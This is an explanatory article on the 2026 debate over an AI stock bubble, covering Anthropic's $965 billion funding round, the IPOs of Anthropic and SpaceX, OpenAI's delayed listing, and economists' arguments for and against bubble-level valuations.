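# AI bubble worries and the 2026 race to the stock market after Anthropic's $965 billion funding round

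## The May 2026 funding round and the three companies preparing to list

In 2026 three American companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic makes the Claude chatbot and coding tools, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had merged with his AI company, xAI, in February. Private investors had valued each at more than $800 billion, and commentators disagreed over whether these valuations reflected the companies' prospects or a bubble, in which prices rise beyond what likely future profits can support and stay there because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. The dispute drew wide press attention on May 28, when Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private funding round.

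### The terms of the round

In May 2026, before its shares traded on any exchange, Anthropic raised $65 billion by selling new shares to investors it chose, at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) named Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital as the lead investors. More than twenty others took part, including Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips that Anthropic's computing depends on. Large cloud-computing companies had already committed $15 billion of the total, including $5 billion from Amazon, so about $50 billion came from new commitments.

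The same announcement put Anthropic's annualized revenue, or run rate, above $47 billion. A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. If calculated from one month, $47 billion means sales of about $3.9 billion that month, and revenue for a whole year would match it only if sales stayed at that level. Companies calculate run rates in different ways, and no auditor checks them. Anthropic also expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than double the quarter before, according to Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*. Four quarters at that level would total $43.6 billion, which is somewhat below the run rate, as expected when sales are rising during the quarter.

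Anthropic's valuation had climbed quickly. The company raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025, then announced valuations of $183 billion that September (Anthropic, 2025) and $380 billion the following February (Anthropic, 2026). The last column below divides each valuation by the revenue run rate closest to it in date, which gives a rough revenue multiple.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation, counting the new money | Run rate | Revenue multiple |
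|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (start of 2025) | about 60 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion (August) | about 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | about 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | about 21 |

The first multiple is probably too high, because sales were already growing between January and March 2025. Even so, investors paid less for each dollar of sales in May 2026 than in March 2025. The valuation rose almost sixteenfold in those fourteen months, but by Anthropic's own figures revenue rose even faster.

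### Pre-money and post-money valuations

The $965 billion is a post-money valuation, meaning that it counts the cash the investors had just put in. Without that cash the figure is the pre-money valuation, in this case $900 billion:

900 + 65 = 965

New investors therefore received roughly 6.7 percent of the company (65 divided by 965). The $965 billion valuation applies the price of that stake to the whole company, including the large majority of shares that did not change hands in the round. It also includes Anthropic's cash. Of the $585 billion increase in valuation between February and May, $65 billion was new cash and $520 billion was a higher price for the existing business.

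OpenAI's most recent round shows how the two measures can cause confusion. The company raised the money in stages. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. That made $840 billion post-money at the time, as Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026) noted. More investors then joined, and on March 31 OpenAI (2026) closed the round at $122 billion and a post-money valuation of $852 billion:

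730 + 122 = 852

When Anthropic announced its funding round, two valuations of OpenAI were in circulation, $730 billion pre-money and $852 billion post-money. Katanich's Euronews article, *World's most valuable AI start-up*, first compared Anthropic's $965 billion with the lower figure, which it called OpenAI's "last reported valuation", and gave the higher one further down. Anthropic's figure includes the new investment and the $730 billion does not, so the first comparison makes Anthropic's lead appear to be $235 billion. Using post-money valuations for both companies, the lead was $113 billion.

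Anthropic was also ahead on revenue. In March, OpenAI had reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized, about half of Anthropic's figure for May. However, the figures are two months apart, and the companies may have calculated them differently.

### How the talk of a bubble entered the reports

Gulf News' *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street* included the words "AI bubble worries" in its full headline. Its text matches, nearly sentence for sentence, the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2026), *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, whose headline instead mentioned surging demand for Claude. A single sentence in that text addresses a bubble, stating that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all still losing more money than they made, which was feeding concerns. The report quotes no investor, analyst or economist on the point.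 The Euronews article repeated the sentence, and the Associated Press gave much the same reason again in November.

Present losses are weak evidence of a bubble, because a company that loses money now may still earn large profits later, and those later profits decide whether its price is too high. Anthropic's losses were also changing. Four days after the round, Fiegerman reported that the company was on pace for its first profitable quarter. A more serious worry, and one much closer to what "bubble" means, is whether future income can cover known future bills. In February the Advisor Perspectives article, a Bloomberg report, had already described growing concern that AI developers and large technology firms were spending too much on data centers and chips with an uncertain payoff. OpenAI alone had said it was committed to more than $1.4 trillion of such spending.

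The first part of the definition compares the price with likely future profits, and the second concerns the buyers' reasons. An anecdote from Eric Ries, who advises Anthropic on governance, bears on the second part. Ries recalled that nobody wanted to invest when he tried to interest people in Anthropic at a valuation of $5 billion, and that he later heard the same people beg to get in at up to $1 trillion. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* quotes him as saying, "I'm reflexively sceptical any time people are willing to pay any price." Buyers who no longer ask the price are a warning sign, but these people may also have changed their minds because the company had since gone from almost no revenue to tens of billions of dollars.

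A high price alone does not prove a bubble, because the same price can be absurd or cheap depending on the company's growth. As an illustration, suppose Anthropic could keep a quarter of its revenue as profit. If revenue stayed at $47 billion, yearly profit would be under $12 billion, and a buyer at $965 billion would need about 82 years to earn the price back. If revenue grew tenfold, yearly profit would be about $118 billion, and the price would be only about eight times that. The Irish Times cited the economist Noah Smith, who considered a multiple of around 20 times sales relatively conservative for a company growing at about 130 percent a quarter, though it is unclear how long such growth can last. By the newspaper's figures, SpaceX stood at more than 90 times revenue.

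A later fall in the share price does not prove that there was a bubble, either. If a company is equally likely to become worth $2 trillion or to fail completely, $1 trillion is a fair price for it, leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk. Buyers who pay that reasonable price still have an even chance of losing everything. Share prices also fall for reasons that have little to do with a company's prospects, such as a rise in interest rates or a sudden increase in the number of shares on sale. And because a bubble can last for years, a price that stays high does not prove that buyers judged well. Showing that a price was a bubble requires showing that it was unreasonable given what buyers could know when they paid it.

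### The listings that investors expected

At the end of May all three companies seemed likely to list within months, and O'Brien reported that month that they were heading for public trading. SpaceX was furthest along. According to Gulf News, Musk would be able to present its offering to investors as soon as the following week. SpaceX's valuation had risen from $800 billion the year before to $1.25 trillion after its merger with xAI. A federal court had just dismissed a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its original nonprofit mission, which removed a major obstacle to an OpenAI listing.

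On June 1 Anthropic announced its own first formal step toward a listing. Fiegerman wrote that its shares could begin trading as soon as the fall, and that OpenAI was preparing to file in the coming weeks and also aiming for a fall listing. In general, the companies had the usual reasons for listing, which were to reach the widest possible range of investors and to give employees and early backers an easier way to turn their shares into cash. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027.

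### How an initial public offering works

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. In the United States it begins with the S-1, a registration document with audited accounts and a list of risks, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. A company may first submit a confidential draft. Anthropic (2026) announced in a short notice on June 1 that it had done so. It said that the draft gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review, and that it had not set a price or number of shares. A confidential draft commits a company to very little and does not let outsiders see its accounts.

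AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that SEC rules require the company to publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the meetings in which managers present the company to large investors. Until that point, investors had to judge Anthropic's finances from run rates and press reports.

The company next proposes a price range. Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in an amended filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale, then collect orders and learn how many shares investors want at each price. SpaceX named a single expected price of $135 in early June instead of a range, which Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* called unconventional.

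A company sets its offer price, which investors with an allocation pay for their shares, the day before trading begins. Anthropic chose $83, above its range, and increased the sale to 980 million shares, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also selling $26 billion of stock privately. Underwriters usually have an option to buy extra shares at the offer price. For SpaceX, Fortune (2026) put the option at up to 83.3 million shares on top of 555.6 million, or 15 percent more.

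The $1.5 trillion is a market value, the share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those not for sale. As with a private valuation, the price paid for a small fraction of the shares is used to value the whole company. Anthropic's public offering covered about 5 percent of the company, and SpaceX's $75 billion sale covered about 4 percent of a company worth $1.77 trillion at the offer price. The shares that outside investors can trade are called the float.

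When trading opens, buyers and sellers set a new price, which can be far from the offer price. Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, about a third above the offer price, according to Morningstar's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Investors who bought minutes after the opening therefore paid a quite different price from those who received shares in the offering, so anyone describing an IPO's performance has to specify the starting price.

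The last step comes months later, when the lock-up ends, sometimes in stages, and insiders and early investors can start selling their shares. At Anthropic, these number in the billions, several times as many as in the offering. Until they can be traded, the market price reflects the views of a fairly small group of holders.

### Events from May to December 2026

- May 28: Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion.
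- June 1: Anthropic submitted a confidential draft S-1 to the SEC.
- June 11: SpaceX fixed its offer price at $135 and raised $75 billion, then the largest IPO in history.
- June 12: SpaceX began trading and closed up 19 percent, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- June 25: Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026).
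- September 11: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview cited by Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.
- November 10: Anthropic published a price range of $70 to $78.
- November 18: Anthropic fixed its offer price at $83 and raised $81 billion.
- November 19: Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the ticker ANT.
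- December 1: OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

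## The case that AI shares are in a bubble

On November 16, 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Gary Gensler told CNN that AI was "already a bubble." Gensler chaired the SEC from 2021 to 2025 and now teaches at MIT. His complaint is about how markets pay for new technologies, not that AI is worthless. *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that capital markets "fund the infrastructure in anticipation of revenues, but the revenues come later," until "you come to a point where it plateaus, it retrenches." *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he cited the railway boom, electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s as precedents.

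The argument is that a new technology draws investment far ahead of revenue, and share prices then come to depend on growth that cannot continue. When growth slows, investors and lenders pull back, and companies that needed new funding to keep expanding can no longer get it.

### Investment ahead of revenue

Gensler cited some estimates that put spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion a year. He also told CNN that large technology companies were spending five times as much in 2026 as three years earlier, according to Kommersant's *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026). The run rates that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported by the end of May add up to about $71 billion, less than a tenth of that yearly spending. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since data centers last for years and their owners also sell capacity to many other customers. Even so, most of the income meant to pay for the construction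 does not exist yet.

The construction may continue for years. A paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, presented in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), projects that spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, a larger share than in the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms. Much of this total is a forecast, and companies can still cancel later projects.

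Companies have to build computing capacity before they can sell it. The danger is that many build for the same future customers, each expecting to win them. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, and Ryan Cummings looked for this problem by comparing what AI developers and the largest cloud companies were spending, and planned to spend, with plausible projections of their earnings. In October 2025, they thought the gap suggested a bubble. In July 2026, *updating our ai bubble call*, a post on Bernstein's blog econjared, described the gap as even wider.

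### Prices that depend on further growth

Buyers at Anthropic's offer price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, need years of further growth. For them to earn 10 percent a year over five years, the company must come to be worth about $2.4 trillion. If the market then values it at 25 times its yearly profit, that profit must be about $97 billion. At a profit margin of 25 percent, the company would need yearly revenue of roughly $390 billion, about eight times its run rate in May.

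Anthropic's sales cannot keep growing at their recent pace. At 130 percent a quarter, the rate that the economist Noah Smith cited, sales multiply 28 times in a year. Two such years would take them from $47 billion to about $37 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States. Buyers are paying before they know when growth will slow. The Harvard Business School professor David Yoffie, quoted in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026), said that no company had ever grown so big so fast and that expectations of further growth would be "off the charts."

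Landymore writes that Musk promised SpaceX would reach yearly revenue of $1 trillion before the end of the decade. SpaceX's market value was more than 90 times its revenue, which implied current revenue of at most $20 billion a year. To meet Musk's target, revenue would have to grow at least fiftyfold in about four years.

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argues that such revenue is close to impossible because AI is cheap. Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, puts the yearly revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI need to become profitable at more than $1 trillion. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The most advanced American models cost up to $40 per million tokens of output, but Chinese companies offer models that Baker considers good enough for most work at a small fraction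 of that. OpenAI and Anthropic have cheap models too, at about 50 cents per million tokens. Baker works out how much of that product they would have to sell to earn $500 billion:

$500 billion ÷ $0.50 per million tokens = 1 quintillion tokens (a 1 followed by 18 zeros)

That is enough text for about 75 trillion twenty-page papers, or some 9,000 for every person alive. Baker finds demand on that scale implausible.

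The calculation depends heavily on the price. At $40 per million tokens, the same revenue requires one-eightieth of the volume. Counting papers also understates demand, because AI agents that write and test software produce far more text than anyone reads. Baker's claim that almost nobody has a use for the most advanced models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sales, which reached tens of billions of dollars while cheaper models were available. The sounder part of the argument is that competition will lower the average price, and the companies will then need an enormous increase in volume just to keep revenue level.

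Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) that even if AI makes profits rise rapidly, by speeding up economic growth and shifting income from workers to owners, today's AI companies are worth their prices only if those profits go to them. This argument does not depend on any forecast of demand. Microsoft and Google earned large profits for decades because customers found it hard to leave. Krugman sees growing evidence that AI companies lack such a hold on their customers, and suggests that some may turn out like WorldCom, the telecommunications company that went bankrupt after the dot-com boom.

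In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* on November 14 (Krugman, 2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said that if a customer complains to Claude about high bills, Claude will suggest trying ChatGPT and provide a file and instructions for switching. He added that as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes, much as an ordinary driver gains nothing from a faster racing car. Furman does not hold the bubble view himself and said he changes sides from day to day.

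### How funding retreats

In December 2025, when credit was plentiful, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, warned that risks build up most when lending is easy and interest rates are falling (Edwards, 2025, *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble*). AI companies and their suppliers then borrowed heavily. By October 1, 2026, the Bank of England had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). Bernstein called this borrowing a new worry, because in 2025 the large technology companies had mostly paid for construction out of their own cash flow.

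Debt makes the timing of revenue matter more, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates while shareholders can wait for a late profit. A company that borrows to build data centers can therefore fail because its customers arrive two years late, even if it forecast eventual demand correctly.

By November borrowing had become more expensive. Condon (2026), in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*, attributed this partly to fears of inflation and partly to the AI sector's huge need for cash. Shares of CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, had dropped 15.5 percent on October 14 because investors feared it could not borrow enough at a low enough cost. Gensler expected companies like CoreWeave to suffer first. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, wrote that lenders were also demanding junk-level yields on the bonds of Oracle, a software company that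 was building data centers but had a less profitable business than its larger rivals to support them.

The American railway boom ended in such a retreat. After the financier Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, more than 100 American railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Railways went on to transform the country, but too late to rescue the investors who had funded them early.

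### Valuation warnings and predictions of a crash

People who worry about a bubble make two different claims. Some say that prices are too high, and others predict a fall.

On December 2, 2025, the Bank of England warned that many valuations were "materially stretched," particularly for technology companies focused on AI. It judged American share prices to be close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble and concluded that this raised the risk of a sharp correction, though it did not forecast one. The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Bank said the risk from stretched share prices remained. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, in remarks published on November 9, saw a danger if markets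 were overvaluing returns, if profits arrived late or if the public lost trust in AI. Bailey also credited AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected.

Bernstein and Krugman go further than the Bank, with reservations. Bernstein settles on "probably a bubble" and says nobody can predict when one will end. Krugman wrote on November 23, after several weeks of falling AI shares, that investors had started to take the warnings seriously. But he was less sure than he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier, because AI is a radically new technology and may not follow historical patterns.

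Gensler does predict a fall, and told CNN that he expected a retrenchment, and with it a recession, to begin before the presidential election of November 2028. A few days later his newsletter, Power and Consequences (2026), in *Agents of Tech*, gave his forecast as "some breakage" within 18 to 30 months, or between about May 2028 and May 2029. Baker thinks the fall has already begun, and wrote on November 23 that there was "still much more to go." Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, said in late 2025 that shares could be in for several bad years, as after 2000.

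Gensler's forecast is the easiest to check, because it has a date. The Bank's warning is much harder to prove wrong, since a risk can be real without ever coming true. Investors who sell on such warnings can miss gains if the fall is slow to come. When the Bank issued its warning in December 2025, Anthropic was discussing a funding round at a valuation of $300 billion. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $965 billion.

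All of these arguments concern the price. There is less evidence for the other part of the definition of a bubble, that buyers are counting on resale. Krugman remembers bars showing financial news instead of sports in the late 1990s, and television shows about reselling houses before 2008. He sees no similar popular craze around AI. Established companies are doing most of the spending, and Krugman wonders whether their billionaire founders are trying to repeat an earlier success. If so, much of the money may be going into bad investments that their owners intend to keep. Those investments could still lose a great deal, but they would not fit the usual definition of a bubble.

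### Shiller's ratio and other measures of the whole market

The economist Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize in 2013, popularized a measure that compares share prices with ten years of profits. It usually covers the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Shiller adjusts the index and its companies' past profits for inflation, then divides the index by the average yearly profits over the previous ten years. If the index is 8,000 and average yearly profits are 200 on the same scale, the ratio is 40. He uses a ten-year average because profits collapse in recessions and surge in booms, so a ratio based on a single bad year would make shares look expensive when they were cheap.

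The ratio stood at about 40 in mid-November 2026, according to Condon, who wrote for the Associated Press that shares had been more expensive only around 2000. In Shiller's data, the ratio peaked at about 44 in December 1999. Condon also wrote that the November level was a third higher than the average since before 1900, which is a mistake. Shiller's monthly ratios begin in 1881 and average about 17, so 40 is more than double the average, and shares look considerably more expensive than the article suggested. A ratio of 40 is a third above 30, which is close to the average for the past three decades alone.

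Still, the ratio can make growing companies look more expensive than they are. If profits rise 10 percent a year after inflation, their ten-year average is only about two thirds of the latest year's profit. Shares priced at 27 times the latest year's profit would then have a ratio of 40. The ratio also can't be used to value Anthropic, which doesn't have ten years of profits to average.

The ratio has been a poor guide to timing. In December 1996, when it was about 28, Shiller and the economist John Campbell told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that shares looked overpriced. The S&P 500 then roughly doubled by March 2000. Even at the bottom of the crash that followed, in October 2002, the index was slightly higher than on the day of their presentation. The ratio has been above its long-run average since the early 1990s, except around the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Campbell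 and Shiller found that high ratios tended to come before poor returns over the following decade, which helps little in predicting the next year.

Judging a single company is no easier. Furman decided in April 2017 that Tesla was a bubble. The carmaker was then worth more than Ford or General Motors but built fewer than 100,000 cars, against roughly ten million for its rivals. Tesla's shares have since risen about 2,000 percent.

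Krugman prefers the ratio of the total value of American shares to GDP, known as the Buffett indicator after Warren Buffett. On September 30, 2026, it was well above its dot-com peak. The ratio covers all shares, but AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the recent rise. Faster economic growth could justify the level, though Krugman notes that productivity was growing only slightly faster than its twenty-year average. Comparisons with earlier decades are less exact because large American companies earn much of their profit abroad, and US GDP leaves out most of that activity.

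### What happened after earlier booms

Investors most often compare the AI boom to the dot-com years. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 70 percent in the dot-com crash, by Krugman's figure. AI shares had fallen by less as of November 23, but Krugman points out that the dot-com crash came in stages, and that the first stage was about as deep as the fall in AI shares up to then. Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at Notre Dame who studies IPOs, told O'Brien (2026), in *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’*, that some companies of that era, such as Amazon, did well, while others failed but still left useful technology behind.

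Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four technology booms that required physical construction ended in a bust. William Gildea, an analyst at the newsletter Exponential View, found about 200 such booms after examining nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Warren and Gildea see two of the warning signs in AI: investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is funding construction. But the earlier busts came after companies built ahead of demand from paying customers, and they find that this has not happened in AI so far. They estimate that current revenue more than covers the yearly cost of the data centers already in service.

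Historical counts like this one may exaggerate the danger, because booms that ended in disaster are easier to find in the records than ones that faded quietly. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided this problem in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by choosing their cases with a fixed rule. They searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups, and in 21 of them prices fell by 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years.

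Fama was right that, on average, shares did not do unusually badly after a run-up, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in the ones that crashed. But the chance of a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20 percent after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to about 50 percent after 100 points and about 80 percent after 150. Crashes were also more likely when prices were more volatile and rose faster toward the end, companies issued more new shares, and younger companies gained more than older ones. Even with these clues, selling early was costly, because prices in the run-ups that crashed typically climbed about another 30 percent before they peaked.

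These odds do not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. The researchers studied whole industries, whose average price moves less than a single company's, and they used daily market prices. Anthropic's rise up to May 2026 took place in a handful of private rounds, with no way to bet against the shares and no daily price from which to measure volatility. One warning sign, heavy issuance of new shares, did appear, since SpaceX and Anthropic held the two largest IPOs on record within six months. The method suits chipmakers and cloud companies better because their shares traded publicly throughout the boom. Anthropic will not have the two years of market prices that the test requires until November 2028.

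## The case that growth justifies the prices

Investors who defend Anthropic's price argue that the company became more valuable because it sold far more. They say a high price alone doesn't show that investors are wrong, and that anyone who calls it a bubble has to explain why the growth would stop. The Irish Times made this argument in June 2026, when it said the price no longer looked obviously excessive and found that at least as striking as Anthropic's climb toward $1 trillion.

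### Valuation and revenue between the same dates

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation multiplied by 5.3 and its annualized revenue by 9.4, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from about 37 to about 21. At the earlier ratio, the company would have been worth about $1.7 trillion in May.

| Period | Valuation multiplied by | Annualized revenue multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
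| March to September 2025 | 3.0 | about 5 |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| February to May 2026 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Revenue grew faster than the valuation in all three periods, though the first revenue figure is rough. Investors who bought in September 2025 did well. They paid 37 times Anthropic's revenue at the time, but that price was less than four times the revenue the company reported nine months later.

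This is good evidence that the earlier prices were reasonable, but weaker evidence about the price in May. Multiples usually fall as a company gets bigger, because each further doubling is harder. Revenue would have to reach about $440 billion a year to multiply by 9.4 again. The choice of example also involves some hindsight, since people discuss Anthropic's price because the company succeeded. And revenue leaves out costs, so the comparison cannot show whether the sales will ever earn a profit.

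The argument is also much stronger for Anthropic than for the other two companies. OpenAI's valuation in March was about 36 times its annualized revenue. SpaceX's multiple was far higher, though it is not strictly comparable because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. An investor who accepts Anthropic's price because of its sales would still need a different argument for SpaceX's.

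### Who makes this case, and what they stand to gain

Dan Ives, who was an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities in May 2026, is probably the best-known optimist about technology shares on Wall Street. As Anthropic neared a trillion-dollar valuation that month, he expected a historic rally in AI shares and gave no warning of a bubble, according to *Anthropic mischt KI-Markt auf* (2026). In June he told O'Brien that Anthropic's filing was "an opening of the floodgates for the IPO market."

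Ives left Wedbush soon afterwards to start Yorkville Ives, a merchant bank that advises companies and invests its own money in their deals. In an interview for *‘I’m an example of what I’ve preached’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he disagreed with "even some of the bubble talk." He thought the AI boom was only in its third inning, with 20 to 30 years of construction still to come. He also said a strict barrier would separate his research from the bank's deals. Even so, a bank that invests in technology companies does better when investors are eager to buy their shares. Wedbush also had an interest, because its AI fund, which carries Ives's name and trades as IVES, held more than $1.1 billion in early July (ETF Trends, 2026).

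Wedbush remained optimistic without him. Its new Anthropic analyst, Ygal Arounian, set a target of $120 a share on November 23, according to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026). That would make Anthropic worth nearly $2.2 trillion. Arounian's case rests on demand for Claude, possible productivity gains at the businesses that use it, and continued spending by the large cloud companies.

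Shortly before Anthropic listed, Ives told clients that the best sign for the offering was its seven cornerstone investors, which commit to buying shares in advance. All seven supplied Anthropic with chips or cloud computing or helped to sell its products, according to 金融界's *AI革命的“重要一步”！Anthropic(ANT.US)IPO本周登场* (2026), a Chinese news report on his note. Ives took their involvement as a sign that demand for computing was real. But suppliers have a reason to invest that other buyers lack, because Anthropic may spend some of the money on their products. A pension fund's purchase would be better evidence of whether the shares were worth the price. Ives also cited reports that investors had ordered at least six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. Such orders are a loose guide to demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want.

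The four investment firms that led the May round backed the same view with money. Lead investors usually see a company's accounts before they buy, so their judgment deserves some weight. But a funding round reflects only the opinions of those who invested, and others may have seen the same accounts and declined. The buyers also stood to gain a lot if others came to agree with them. Their shares had gained roughly 40 percent on paper at the November offer price, excluding the new money from the listing.

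Thomas Terrats has made the most detailed version of this argument since the listing. He runs Vessel, which sells software and services to venture capital and private equity firms and builds its AI agents on Claude. In *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), he argues that the institutions that bought Anthropic's shares wanted to own the layer on which other companies build their products. Makers of legal, accounting and coding software rely on a handful of advanced models, and they buy more from the models' developers as they grow. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers of this kind. According to its S-1, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months.

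That large increase suggests that the growth did not come from just a few companies. But 11,900 customers at the $100,000 minimum would bring in only about $1.2 billion a year, so most of the revenue must come from customers that spend far more. Terrats concedes that two customers provide nearly a quarter of revenue and that many of the largest have no long-term contract. He notes that 11 of the 15 largest American IPOs since 2006 traded below their offer price a year later. He considers the pessimists' case real but short-sighted, and thinks the shares suit people who expect Anthropic's models to be among the few that win. His company benefits if customers share that expectation. In the same article, he urges investment firms to automate their back offices with AI, which is the kind of work Vessel does.

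People with less at stake have made a simpler argument, that demand for AI exists. In a Northeastern University article (2026), an academic named Krishnan contrasted ChatGPT with the dot-com companies, saying that people use and pay for it. Tim Law, an analyst at the research firm IDC who worked at an internet company during the dot-com boom, told O'Brien that he "thoroughly" believed demand was there and would grow. But paying customers do not protect investors from a high price. Marc Meyer, a professor of entrepreneurship at Northeastern, recalled that shares of Sun Microsystems fell from about $70 to $5 in the dot-com crash. Sun was a leading server maker with billions of dollars in sales, and its shares had peaked at little more than ten times revenue, well below Anthropic's multiple in May.

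Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, estimated that Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion, a record, by selling its shares for less than they fetched on the first day (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). Optimists can conclude that the company charged less than buyers would pay, though pessimists can answer that a rush of eager buyers is typical of a bubble.

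### How uncertainty about growth can raise a fair price

The case so far relies on past growth. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), the University of Chicago economists Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi defend high prices on the basis of future growth, arguing that a company is worth more when investors are less sure how fast it will grow. They say the technology shares of 2000 were "not necessarily" overpriced.

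A simple example shows why. If a company's revenue grows by 20 percent a year for ten years, it multiplies by 6.2:

1.20¹⁰ = 6.2

Now suppose that growth will be either 10 percent or 30 percent a year, with an even chance of each. The average growth rate is still 20 percent, but the average outcome is higher:

(1.10¹⁰ + 1.30¹⁰) ÷ 2 = (2.6 + 13.8) ÷ 2 = 8.2

If the company's value in ten years depends on its revenue at that point, the company with uncertain growth is worth about a third more today. Because of compounding, ten years of fast growth raise revenue above the average-growth outcome by more than ten years of slow growth lower it. This effect comes from uncertainty about which growth rate will last, not from ordinary good and bad years. If a coin toss set the rate afresh each year, the average outcome would be 6.2 again.

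Pástor and Veronesi illustrate the point with a standard formula for valuing a share, the Gordon growth model. It divides the next yearly dividend, D, by the gap between the return that investors require, r, and the rate at which dividends grow, g:

P = D ÷ (r − g)

If investors require 20 percent a year, a price of 50 times the dividend makes sense only if dividends grow by 18 percent a year forever. But if growth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of about 13 percent is enough. If growth were known to be 13 percent, the same share would be worth only about 14 times its dividend.

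Much of that extra value comes from the most extreme cases. Growth in the example ranges from about 6 percent to just under 20 percent, and the formula gives enormous prices as growth approaches the required return. A share with 19.9 percent growth would be worth 1,000 times its dividend. No company can grow at that rate forever, so the economists' full model instead assumes that unusually high profits fade slowly and that competitors may arrive at any time and wipe out the rest.

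They then calculated how much investor uncertainty would justify the prices of March 10, 2000, when the Nasdaq index peaked. The amount was high, but they considered it plausible because it also implied price swings about as large as the real ones. Other evidence also suggested high uncertainty. Profits varied widely between technology companies, share prices reacted strongly to earnings reports, and companies were going public unusually young. The economists argued that irrational buying was not needed to explain the prices, but they did not claim that investors had been fully rational.

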